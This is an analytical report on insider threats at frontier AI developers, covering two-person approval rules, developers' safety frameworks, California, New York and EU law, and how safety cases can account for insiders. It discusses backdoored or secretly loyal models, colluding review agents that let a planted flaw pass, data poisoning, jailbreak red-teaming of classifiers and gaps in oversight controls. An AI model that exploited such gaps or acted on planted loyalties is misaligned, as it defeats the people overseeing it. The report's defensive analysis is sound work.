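The second person has to be someone the executive can't dismiss, promote or pay. This could be a board member with technical staff, or an outside organisation that holds part of the key. The company could require everyone, including its founders, to get this outside approval for a few actions, such as exporting the weights of its most capable model or training it to favour particular people. The outsider would also have to understand the request. Otherwise they might sign whatever the technical staff put forward, like a guard who watches a technician without understanding the work.

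An outsider needs a veto only over actions that release the weights or secretly change a model's behaviour. The company's leaders could still shut down a model, withdraw it or restore an older version on their own authority. This limit addresses the reasonable objection that the leaders are responsible for the company's safety, and that an outsider who can block them might also block an urgent security fix.

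The company's owners and directors could abolish even this arrangement, but they would have to do so openly and in advance, which is much harder than sending a message to a junior engineer.

### One person on both sides

A newer problem is that AI agents can take the place of the people a two-person rule requires. Banerjee and Aarne cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, who reported that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025. If an engineer tells an agent what to write and then approves the change, the records may show an author and a reviewer even though only one person took part. The engineer could also have one agent write the change and another approve it, in which case the records would show an approval but no human author or reviewer.

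The remedy is to count people instead of accounts. Every action by an agent, or by any further agents it starts, should carry the name of the person directing it. The approval system should reject any request that names the same person as requester and approver. This is simple when an agent works for one engineer, but much harder when a large group of agents takes instructions from several people over a week. When the system can't determine who is responsible, it should require approval from two people who weren't involved in the work.

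If a company still wants an agent to do the first review, the security team should choose the model and write its instructions, and the person requesting the change should not be able to edit either. But the requester can try to influence the agent through the change itself, for example in code comments, so a human should make the final decision on any change that affects weights or safeguards.

Even two honest engineers may not provide independent checks if both rely on agents that run on the same model. If an insider has put a backdoor in that model, one agent could write a flaw and the other could overlook it. Using a different developer's model for the review would make this less likely, but it would mean showing the company's code to a competitor. An older model from before the suspected tampering would avoid sharing the code but may be worse at finding flaws.

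In February, Anthropic wrote that people still frequently took part in and reviewed every critical part of its research, but that it expected this to change. As people do less of the work themselves, they will lose some of the detailed knowledge a reviewer needs to recognise a wrong act. A company may need to keep some engineers familiar with the systems they review, even when agents could do all the work faster.

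### The cost in speed

Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of the measures they recommend, including some that need several people's approval, would slow work enough to discourage companies from adopting them. The burden depends mostly on how many actions the rule covers. If 100 people each make ten requests a week and a proper review takes ten minutes, the reviews take about 167 hours a week, the work of more than four full-time employees. Waiting for approval may be a greater burden, since an engineer whose experiment is ready at six in the evening may have to leave expensive processors idle until a colleague arrives in the morning.

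If the rule covered only weight exports and there were five a month, the reviews would take less than an hour in total. The company would have time to spend half a day on each one. Reviewers would also look more closely at five unusual requests than at 4,000 ordinary ones, so a narrower rule would probably be safer as well as less work.

Two-person rules should first cover actions that nobody can reverse, then those that affect many users before anyone notices. For less dangerous changes, the company can save time by letting work start during the review. For example, an engineer could try a new system prompt on a test version immediately and need approval only before releasing it to the public.

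The rule is least practical for everyday use of a helpful-only model. A researcher who tests a model's knowledge of viruses may send it thousands of questions, and no colleague could approve each one. A second person can instead approve the project, its purpose and the date access ends, but monitoring has to cover the questions themselves.

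## What AI developers have promised and what the law requires

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, documents that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the protections they plan to add when a model has them. Developers began writing these frameworks voluntarily. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the frameworks have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

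A framework can contain commitments, goals and recommendations, which are easy to confuse. A commitment is a promise by the company, while a goal is something it intends to achieve but may not. A recommendation may be only the company's view of what everyone in the industry should do.

### The insiders Anthropic left out

Until 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was built around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of protections that became stricter as models became more capable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) applied the third level, ASL-3, to any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The ASL-3 security standard was supposed to protect the weights of such a model against most thieves, including "internal employees".

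Anthropic promised robust controls against "basic" insiders, meaning those without even temporary access to systems that process weights. A footnote excluded insiders working for a state and "sophisticated" insiders, who have the best opportunity to reach the weights because they have such access or can request it.

The previous version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The wider exclusion took effect on 14 May 2025, and eight days later Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The timing makes it look as if the company relaxed the standard just before having to meet it.

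Anthropic's reason was that it expected the danger from weapons to come from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Only a few employees might be able to steal a model, so Anthropic thought they made little difference to the risk. For models that automate AI research, it was more worried about sabotage by the models themselves, which doesn't require stolen weights.

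This makes sense for an employee who steals a model for personal use, since a few employees add little to the risk from millions of customers. But if the employee publishes the weights, many people get a model without safeguards, which is what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

The exclusion covered theft but not misuse. Under the same policy, Anthropic could give trusted users a model with weaker safeguards only if it showed that other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and logging, provided equivalent assurance. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the eleven-month gap on the human feedback platforms. Version 2.2 of the policy was in force for about nine of those months.

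### Whether cloud providers' staff are insiders

Anthropic runs Claude in other companies' data centres, including Amazon's and Google's. In late 2025, Oliver Habryka, who leads the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, argued on the forum that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy.

The ASL-3 standard covered "corporate espionage teams", and Habryka saw no reason to exempt teams at the cloud companies, some of which build competing models. A senior executive at one of these companies could give such a team physical access to the machines that run Claude. Habryka thought a competent team with that access could probably extract the weights.

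Anthropic replied that it applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including in the cloud, and that it could not discuss particular partnerships. This answers the charge that Anthropic had looser rules for the cloud, but it does not show whether the rules would stop a host determined to get in.

Version 2.2 does not settle the matter. If a cloud company's engineers count as insiders, those with lasting access to the machines are "sophisticated" insiders, whom the policy excluded. The policy also excluded about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state and the skill to invent new attacks, and a very large technology company might count as one. But the policy required Anthropic to document how it would meet the standard in a partner's environment, so Anthropic can't have meant to ignore the cloud altogether.

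Habryka's reading seems more natural for a team acting on a rival executive's orders, because Anthropic never authorised anyone to use the machines that way. A technician who maintains the servers and decides to steal from them is much more like an insider. Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on who counts as an insider, but the weights are equally exposed in either case, so a security team should plan for both.

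### A standard that includes the chief executive

By July 2026, Anthropic's published view of insiders was very different. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists several levels of AI capability and gives the company's plans and its recommendations for the whole industry at each level. One level is automated research and development (R&D), when AI does the work of large research teams or greatly speeds it up.

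At that level, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the most access possible would not be "significantly enabled to cause catastrophic harm". The argument must cover internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, and people changing models without permission. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy, and compartmentalisation, controls or monitoring strong enough to stop anyone from getting around it, including contractors, the most privileged technical staff and the company's CEO.

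A separate recommendation at the same level is that stealing model weights should not make any user or team, even one backed by a leading state, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this probably requires security at about RAND's fourth level.

Together, these recommendations cover insiders who use, change or copy a model, which is more than most frameworks attempt. However, they address some insiders late. For models that can help make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's recommendations concern people who misuse the product or steal the weights, and an employee with a helpful-only model does neither. Anthropic has had protections against the weapons risk in place since May 2025, but the standard it recommends for such an employee applies only once AI can transform research.

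Anthropic also says of its recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will no longer be able to do useful safety research.

That is a serious argument against promising a unilateral pause, but a weaker one against promising controls on a developer's own staff. If an insider gave Claude a secret loyalty, everyone who relied on Claude would be in danger, regardless of how good OpenAI's security was. Controls on insiders would also set a developer back much less than a pause would, although some would slow research.

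### What Anthropic does promise

Anthropic's own plan for the same capability level mentions human insiders only in the "eyes on everything" goal. The recommendation is stricter because it calls for a strong argument that an insider would fail.

Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as public targets against which it will grade itself, not "hard commitments". Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a project to prove that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, so that nobody could secretly swap in another model. By October 2026, Anthropic had a prototype running on its production systems and was signing all its internal model traffic. The signatures had revealed one extremely rare and harmless fault. This is progress against an insider who replaces a model after training.

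Another project was a small-scale trial of extreme security measures, such as isolated networks. In May, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from the middle of that month to the end of September to put the resources into more immediate security work. It then built test environments to measure how much the measures would reduce productivity, but gave physical security less attention. The change of plan may well have been sensible, but it also shows how free the company is to revise a goal.

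Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. If it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will require a strong argument along the lines of its industry recommendations, and will delay its work if necessary. It similarly promises to match its competitors' overall level of protection if every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of its own. The insider recommendation could become binding in either situation, but Anthropic decides whether the situation has arisen, and acknowledges that it will often lack the information to be sure.

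Anthropic's firmer promises are mostly about procedure. The company has promised to either follow the protections described in its Risk Reports or report noteworthy changes. This promise covers the rule, which Anthropic described in February, that a second employee must approve access to weights. Anthropic has also promised to commission an outside check of its procedures about once a year.

The policy gives the CEO a great deal of power. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers create anyway. Anonymous reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a member of the board. The policy has no similar rule for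 reports about the CEO, even though its recommendation treats the CEO as a possible threat.

Version 3.4 also lets Anthropic share its unredacted Risk Reports with as few as 200 employees, instead of all regular staff, as before. The others see a version with minimal redactions. This limits what a disgruntled employee can leak about the company's weak points, but it also means that fewer employees can notice when the full report is wrong.

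### The threshold that Anthropic has now met

Anthropic's policy gives two ways to reach the automated R&D threshold. The first is that the company's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that AI progress doubles in speed, and automation is plausibly responsible for much of the change and likely to speed up progress further. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two normally would. For example, if models' effective scale, the company's measure of progress, normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled rate.

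On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not seem to meet the threshold, though the company was not certain. The statements are compatible because the system card was about a single model, while the statement to the Commission was about where the company's research is going.

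Anthropic's models may have crossed the threshold some time before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had done so by 15 July, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of the report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

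By Anthropic's account, then, the industry has reached the point where a developer should be able to show that its CEO could not misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. It is less clear what Anthropic must do about this. Its commitments about competitors apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold, and it has not given that label to any model it has released. It told the commission that it was still "evaluating the implications".

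Version 2.2 would have been stricter. It required at least ASL-4 security, designed to stop theft by states, before Anthropic trained or deployed a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. But Anthropic had not yet written the ASL-4 standard, so nobody knows how it would have treated insiders.

Version 3.4 does require Anthropic to discuss in each Risk Report whether it has crossed the thresholds and, where relevant, whether it is meeting the matching standards. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, and the last came out in August, so the next is due by about February 2027. That report should state whether Anthropic believes it meets its own recommendation on insiders, since a plain "no" would be more useful than another description of the controls.

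On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay its latest model by six more weeks to improve the safeguards, and would also limit employees' use of it. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the CEO, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Limiting internal use also reduces the risk from insiders, but the decision was voluntary, and the people who made it can reverse it.

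### The other developers

Other developers have made fewer statements about insiders. The table compares Anthropic's policies with documents that four competitors published in 2025. Developers revise these documents often (Anthropic issued five versions of its own between February and July 2026), so the details may have changed since.

| Developer and document | Insiders covered | Actions covered | When it applies | Kind of statement |
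|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025, since replaced) | Staff without access to systems that process weights | Theft | Help with known weapons; automation of entry-level AI research | Commitment |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Everyone, including the CEO | Use, change and theft | Automated R&D | Recommendation, binding only in some circumstances |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Staff in general, through limits on access | Mainly theft | "High" capability | Commitment to adequate security, with example controls |
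| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Depends on the matching RAND level | Mainly theft | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | Recommended security levels |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Staff outside a small group with access | Mainly theft | "High" and "critical" risk | Commitment, with limits on feasibility |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Not specified | Theft | No separate threshold | Description of current security |

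OpenAI's framework requires strong security once a model reaches "High" capability, for example when it could help a novice make a known biological weapon. The framework also covers some AI agents that the company uses only internally. At the next level, "Critical", OpenAI would have to stop development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The framework's example controls include giving people no more access than they need. That is good practice against insiders, but an outsider cannot tell from it which employees OpenAI thinks it could stop.

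Google DeepMind ties its recommendations to RAND's levels. For a model that could give significant help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, it recommends roughly level 2, which is not designed to stop malicious insiders. It recommends level 3, the first level that is, for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for those that automate it. Like Anthropic, it asks for more protection against insiders when AI can do research than when AI can help with a weapon. Its framework also provides for a safety review of models with advanced research abilities before large-scale internal use, but that review mainly concerns the models' own behaviour.

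Google argues that one company's security is worth much less if the rest of the field doesn't match it. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Both positions have the same weakness as Anthropic's when the danger is an insider tampering with the company's own model.

In its 2025 framework, Meta said it would limit access to a high-risk model to a core research team. For a critical-risk model, it would stop development, limit access to a small number of experts, and protect the model against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The framework still relied on trusting the few experts who kept their access, and the phrase "commercially practicable" gave Meta wide discretion over how much protection to provide.

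xAI wrote that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. A disgruntled engineer is a motivated non-state actor in the ordinary sense of the words, but xAI may have been thinking of hackers. The framework came out three months after somebody at xAI got around its review process and changed Grok's prompt, so xAI had good reason to be more specific about its own staff.

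Chinese developers have published fewer comparable commitments. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed general safety commitments organised by an industry association. These cover testing and the security of data and infrastructure, among other things, but set no standard for how capable an insider a company should be able to withstand. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a more detailed framework. It is a general proposal for managing risk and does not commit DeepSeek or Alibaba to anything.

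The omission matters less for theft when a developer publishes its weights, as DeepSeek does, since anyone can download them. Tampering matters at least as much as it would if the weights were private, because the developer can't recall the copies.

### California's SB 53

American states and the EU now require some of what developers used to do voluntarily, but leave most of the detail to the companies.

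| Law or code | Whom it binds | When it applies | What it requires on insiders | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Large developers of the most advanced models | Since 1 January 2026 | A published description of how the company secures unreleased weights and manages risk from internal use | Which insiders to plan for, and how strong the controls are |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same companies | From 1 January 2027 | Much the same description | Much the same choices |
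| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Underlying duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Specific measures, including background checks | How capable an insider to plan for, and which alternative measures to use |

SB 53 applies mainly to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties", which includes insiders. "Unreleased" presumably covers the weights of a model like Claude, because Anthropic sells access to the model but doesn't publish the weights.

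The company must also describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, and review its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it sends the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of that risk.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident has to threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the model has to contribute in one of a few listed ways. The definition would cover an employee using a helpful-only model to create a biological weapon, but it might not cover an executive secretly training a model to favour his own interests, unless the result was a cyberattack or another of the listed harms.

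The incident-reporting rules leave a more surprising gap. A company must report unauthorised access to its weights, or their modification or theft, within 15 days, but only if the incident results in death or bodily injury. If an engineer copied a model in January and nobody had used it to hurt anyone by June, the company would apparently have nothing to report under that heading, even though the authorities have the best chance of finding the copy in those early months.

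SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, so a company could probably comply by describing rather weak controls and following them. The law's strength is that it legally binds companies to what they publish. A company that breaks its own framework, or makes materially misleading statements about it, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with billions of dollars in revenue, the embarrassment would probably do more harm than the fine.

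Legal liability also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that promises to stop even its own CEO can break that promise in far more ways than one that mentions "appropriate access controls". Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, so its recommendation about insiders in the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't become a legal duty just because the policy is public.

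SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A large developer must give employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents an anonymous way to report dangers, and may not retaliate against them. The protection covers only these employees, so it would not help a contractor on a human feedback platform who noticed that a classifier was missing.

### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 was quite different from California's law. It would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights whenever the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt, and to have reasonable protections against misuse by sophisticated actors.

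Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish and follow a framework that covers internal use and the security of unreleased weights. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

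The faster report is the most useful addition for dealing with insiders, but it helps only if the company knows about the incident. Like California, New York leaves the company to decide how determined an insider it should be able to stop.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the act and show in some other way that it does.

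Appendix 4.4 is about insider threats, and is more specific than anything in the American laws. Companies that sign agree to:

- carry out background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, or might reasonably obtain such access;
- train staff to recognise and report insider threats;
- run models in isolated environments, so that it is harder for a model to copy itself out;
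- check training data for signs of tampering.

The phrase "might reasonably obtain" is useful because it could cover an executive who has no access today but could order someone to grant it. But background checks are a modest defence against such an executive.

Other measures in the same appendix may do more to restrain insiders. These include keeping a record of everywhere weights are stored, regularly reviewing access permissions, and limiting how many people can reach the weights through an interface without special protections. A company may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

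The code also requires each company to set a "security goal" that names the kinds of attacker it intends to withstand, and these must include insiders. Anthropic's 2025 exclusion would be awkward to repeat under the code, at least without an explanation. But each company still decides how capable an insider to plan for. It could plan for an engineer acting alone and not for one backed by a foreign intelligence service, provided it can defend that choice to the European Commission's AI Office.

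The security measures focus on weights, so they deal better with theft and tampering than with misuse of helpful-only models. The act may not cover some of these models. One of its recitals, which help courts interpret the law, suggests that a company's own model is exempt if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. A model kept for research might be exempt, but it's less clear whether a model that helps build the next public one would be.

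The code has stricter reporting rules than SB 53, giving companies five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. The Commission has been able to enforce the act against these providers since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market in August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

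### Proposals for an American federal law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's CEO, outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. None is specifically about insiders. The closest is embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with much the same access as an employee.

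Anthropic has already begun to work with such evaluators. Johnson names METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Evaluators could notice that an executive had bypassed a control, or that an exemption covered thousands of people nobody had vetted. Their authorised access to the company's systems would also make them insiders, so the company would need to vet and monitor them without discouraging them from reporting what they found.

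Anthropic invited its evaluators voluntarily, and a federal law could give them a right to stay even if the CEO wanted them gone.

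## How a safety case can account for insiders

Evaluators and regulators who check a developer's safety claims need to know which people those claims cover. Developers often leave out the employees with the most access, and readers can easily miss this because the reason differs from one document to the next.

### Who the published arguments leave out

Red teams that test for misuse usually pose as customers. In 2026 Anthropic built an automated system to test its biological weapons classifiers in this way. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of targets the company has completed or changed, compares the system with outsiders who had looked for jailbreaks in return for rewards. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 cases and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests took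 weeks or months.

This is good evidence about outsiders, but not about an employee with a helpful-only model. The system may also add a risk, because any employee who can run it can find jailbreaks quickly.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 argues that the model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by its own actions. It excludes threats in which "intentional harmful actions by humans play a central role". That limit is sensible for a report about a model's behaviour, but part of the argument still depends on people. Anthropic reasons that Opus 4.6 closely resembles Opus 4.5, which had shown no sign of dangerous goals in wide use. It acknowledges that it can't definitively rule out that someone made such similar models behave very differently by poisoning data or otherwise sabotaging training. The argument therefore assumes that no insider has tampered with the model,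 even though tampering is outside the report's scope.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic placed sophisticated insiders outside its security standard but did not make clear who they are. One appendix lists them separately from people with lasting access to systems that process weights, which suggests that "sophisticated" refers to skill. A footnote on the next page classifies them by access instead. An unskilled engineer who asks for an afternoon's access would be sophisticated under the footnote but perhaps not under the appendix. Anthropic also said the report assessed its activities as a whole, so readers could take its low risk ratings to cover the employees it had excluded from the security standard.

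Some developers do address insiders. Delaney and colleagues quote OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards to resist malicious people inside the company as well as outside it. In February, Anthropic described monitoring its servers and employees' devices for malicious insiders as well as outside attackers. The company gave detection rates for its monitor of misbehaving models, but not for this monitoring. Its separate screening for misuse such as weapons development covered internal traffic "heavily but not universally".

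In its August report, Anthropic judged the risk of people deliberately making a model misaligned to be low, because such tampering would be hard to hide and few people would want to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz also guesses that the risk is low, but points out that someone could plant a flaw for a limited purpose and cause far more harm than they intended. For example, an employee might train a model to hide one executive's mistakes and accidentally teach it to be deceptive in general.

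Insiders appear in these documents, but only in parts of the argument. An employee who asks a helpful-only model for help with a weapon doesn't have to get past the classifiers that the red team attacked or steal the model's weights, and the harm would not originate with the model.

### The premise that an insider breaks

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk of misuse low. An imaginary developer has a red team try to get dangerous help from its AI assistant and measures how much effort this takes. The developer enters the result into an "uplift model", which calculates how much the extra effort deters misuse and how much risk remains. After release, the developer keeps updating the estimate so that it can respond if the safeguards become easier to evade.

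The argument relies on the premise that anyone who wants dangerous help has to make roughly the same effort as the red team. Suppose the red team needs 200 hours to get a useful set of answers. Many customers with bad intentions would give up long before that. But an employee with access to a helpful-only model just has to type the questions, even if the red team had needed 2,000 hours.

The method can still work if the developer does a separate calculation for its staff, setting the effort to zero and counting only the people who have access. The updates after release need a similar change, because a developer that monitors only its customers won't notice misuse by employees.

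Theft and tampering invalidate other premises of the safety case. A thief can run the model without the safeguards that the red team tested, and an insider who changes the model can make the released version differ from the tested one.

### Four ways to treat insiders

A developer can openly exclude insiders from its safety case, which keeps red-team results interpretable. If skilled outsiders spend 500 hours attacking a classifier and fail, readers have a good idea of what it can withstand. If the developer averaged this result with an exercise in which an employee reached an unrestricted model in five minutes, the average would be useless for judging the danger from either outsiders or insiders. Openly excluding insiders is also much better than claiming a defence that doesn't exist, since regulators and the company's own staff might rely on that claim.

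Excluding insiders from a safety case does not reduce the risk they pose, so the developer should repeat the exclusion beside any overall rating and name the document that covers them. If no such document exists, the developer should not present the rating as covering the whole company.

Once AI can automate research, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends capping the harm that any insider can do, including the CEO, which is a far more ambitious measure. A cap does not require anyone to judge an insider's character, so it works against a spy, an honest engineer under threat, and an intruder with the engineer's password. It also holds if the company doubles its staff, whereas an argument based on trust weakens with every new employee.

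Proving that the cap works is difficult. Anthropic's version covers even the people with the most access, so a single overlooked way around the cap could invalidate the argument. A cap is most practical for rare actions such as exporting weights, which the developer can restrict to a few well-guarded systems. It is much harder to apply to the thousands of questions that researchers ask a helpful-only model, because a malicious question may look exactly like a test.

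Delaney and colleagues set a more modest standard, arguing that a developer need only show that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond public AI systems and other available tools. The developer can test this experimentally without knowing its employees' intentions, and one result covers everyone with similar skills who can query the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), one study they cite, is a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices. It found that language models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks. A similar result for a new helpful-only model would be reassuring about an employee with no training in biology, but less so about a virologist.

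Arguments that a model adds little to what an insider can already do will probably not hold as models improve, and Delaney and colleagues expect them to weaken faster than other arguments. They also don't apply to an insider who plants a backdoor, since that person exploits other people's trust in the model and doesn't need its advice.

The developer also has to compare what an employee can get the model to answer with what a member of the public can. A test of knowledge might not show this difference, because a helpful-only version of a public model may score no higher than the public version. The comparison becomes more favourable if a competitor releases a dangerous model with poor safeguards, even though everyone is then less safe.

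The last option is to estimate the risk in numbers. The developer then has to write down assumptions it could otherwise leave vague, and can compare very different measures, such as shortening the access list and reading more of the logs. The obvious objection is that most of the inputs are guesses.

A developer can combine these approaches. It could cap exports of weights, argue, while it remains true, that the model adds little capability when it answers ordinary queries, and state openly that the safety case does not cover insiders who have a foreign state's help. Estimates could help it decide which controls to pay for.

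### Multiplying the estimates

The simplest estimate of the yearly risk multiplies four numbers:

people with access × yearly chance that each turns malicious × chance that the controls fail × added chance of a catastrophe if they fail

Suppose that one person in 10,000 turns malicious each year, the controls fail against 10% of malicious insiders, and each failure adds a 1% chance of catastrophe. These figures are invented. For 100 people, the added risk of catastrophe is 100 × 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000 a year.

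The chance of having at least one malicious insider is easier to calculate because it depends only on the first two numbers. For 2,000 people, it is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18% a year.

| People with access | Yearly chance of at least one malicious insider | Estimated yearly risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4% | One in 250,000 |
| 100 | 1% | One in 100,000 |
| 2,000 | 18% | One in 5,000 |

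The number of people is the only input a company can simply count. If each of the other three inputs could be ten times higher or lower, the estimate for 100 people could range from one in 100 million to one in 100.

Those extremes are unlikely, because all three guesses would have to be badly wrong in the same direction. If the errors are instead independent, and each guess has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of the truth, the risk has a 90% chance of lying between about one in 5 million and one in 2,000. (This calculation uses lognormal distributions and caps the probabilities at 100%.) The average risk is roughly one in 7,000, about 15 times the product of the best guesses, because a few high-risk combinations raise the average more than the many low-risk ones lower it. A developer that reports only the product of its best guesses will therefore tend to understate the risk.

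A company can't learn much about the risk of malicious insiders from its own record. If 100 people work for three years without a single malicious insider, the yearly chance for each person could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. To show that this chance is below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 person-years without a case. That is 15 years of work by 2,000 people, and the company would have to be sure that it hadn't missed anyone.

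The formula is better for choosing between controls than for declaring a risk acceptable, because its comparisons are more dependable than its totals. Cutting the access list from 2,000 people to 100 reduces the estimate by 95% whatever the other three numbers are, provided that the people who keep access are no more dangerous than those who lose it. Halving the chance that the controls fail halves the estimate. The formula also ignores collusion, which can matter a great deal when colleagues share a grievance.

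### Evidence of means, motive and opportunity

Developers have more to report than these four numbers. Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide to fit the reporting rules in California, New York and the EU. The guide lists what a developer could submit about each part of the insider problem.

As evidence about insiders' means, the developer would report trials and test scores on tasks relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks, with public models for comparison. It would also test whether its models refuse clearly harmful requests from authorised staff, which matters for employees who have no access to a helpful-only version.

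Evidence about motive includes background checks for high-risk jobs, violations of security rules (whether or not anybody meant harm), and the number of people the company has flagged as possible risks. Delaney and colleagues consider a low number of flagged people reassuring if the vetting is thorough. But a team that never looked for risks would flag few people too, so the developer should also report how well the team does in tests.

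To assess insiders' opportunity, the developer would count the employees and contractors in each access tier, and those who can use versions with weaker safeguards. The count should include people with access to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable, since a company might easily neglect these models once it has a better one. The developer would also describe its logs and approval rules, report past breaches, and test its defences against insiders backed by a foreign intelligence service.

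Delaney and colleagues think evidence about opportunity is strongest when people regularly attack the controls. They expect motive to matter most in the long run, but their reason concerns AI models, which may become too capable for controls to hold. A developer can't test an employee in thousands of staged situations, as it can a model, and Delaney and colleagues accept that even world-class vetting will miss some people, particularly foreign agents. A safety case about people should therefore rest mainly on evidence about opportunity.

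The guide also specifies when to revise the case. If a change or an unforeseen incident significantly undermines the argument, the developer should submit a full update within 14 days. If only part of the argument is affected, the developer should submit an update on the changed parts within the same period. If the argument still holds, the developer should report every three months. A new system prompt would not normally require a fresh assessment. That makes sense for routine edits, but a developer should treat any edit that bypassed review, however small, as a failure of its controls.

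Developers would also have to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain why they left out any of the listed evidence. A company could still leave its most privileged insiders out of its safety case, but it would have to give a reason.

### Confidential evidence and outside checks

Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers give regulators the evidence about insiders in a confidential annex, separate from the evidence about misbehaving models. They worry that a malicious employee could use a detailed description of access rules, monitoring and vetting as a guide. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, in which hired attackers look for weaknesses.

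Secrecy helps against outsiders and junior staff who don't know where the gaps are, but much less against the engineers who built the controls. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who probably include some of the people with the most access.

It also means fewer people can spot mistakes. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that reporting is valuable only if regulators can assess what they receive. A regulator with a small staff may have to accept a company's description of its own logs, even though the company may not know what is missing from them.

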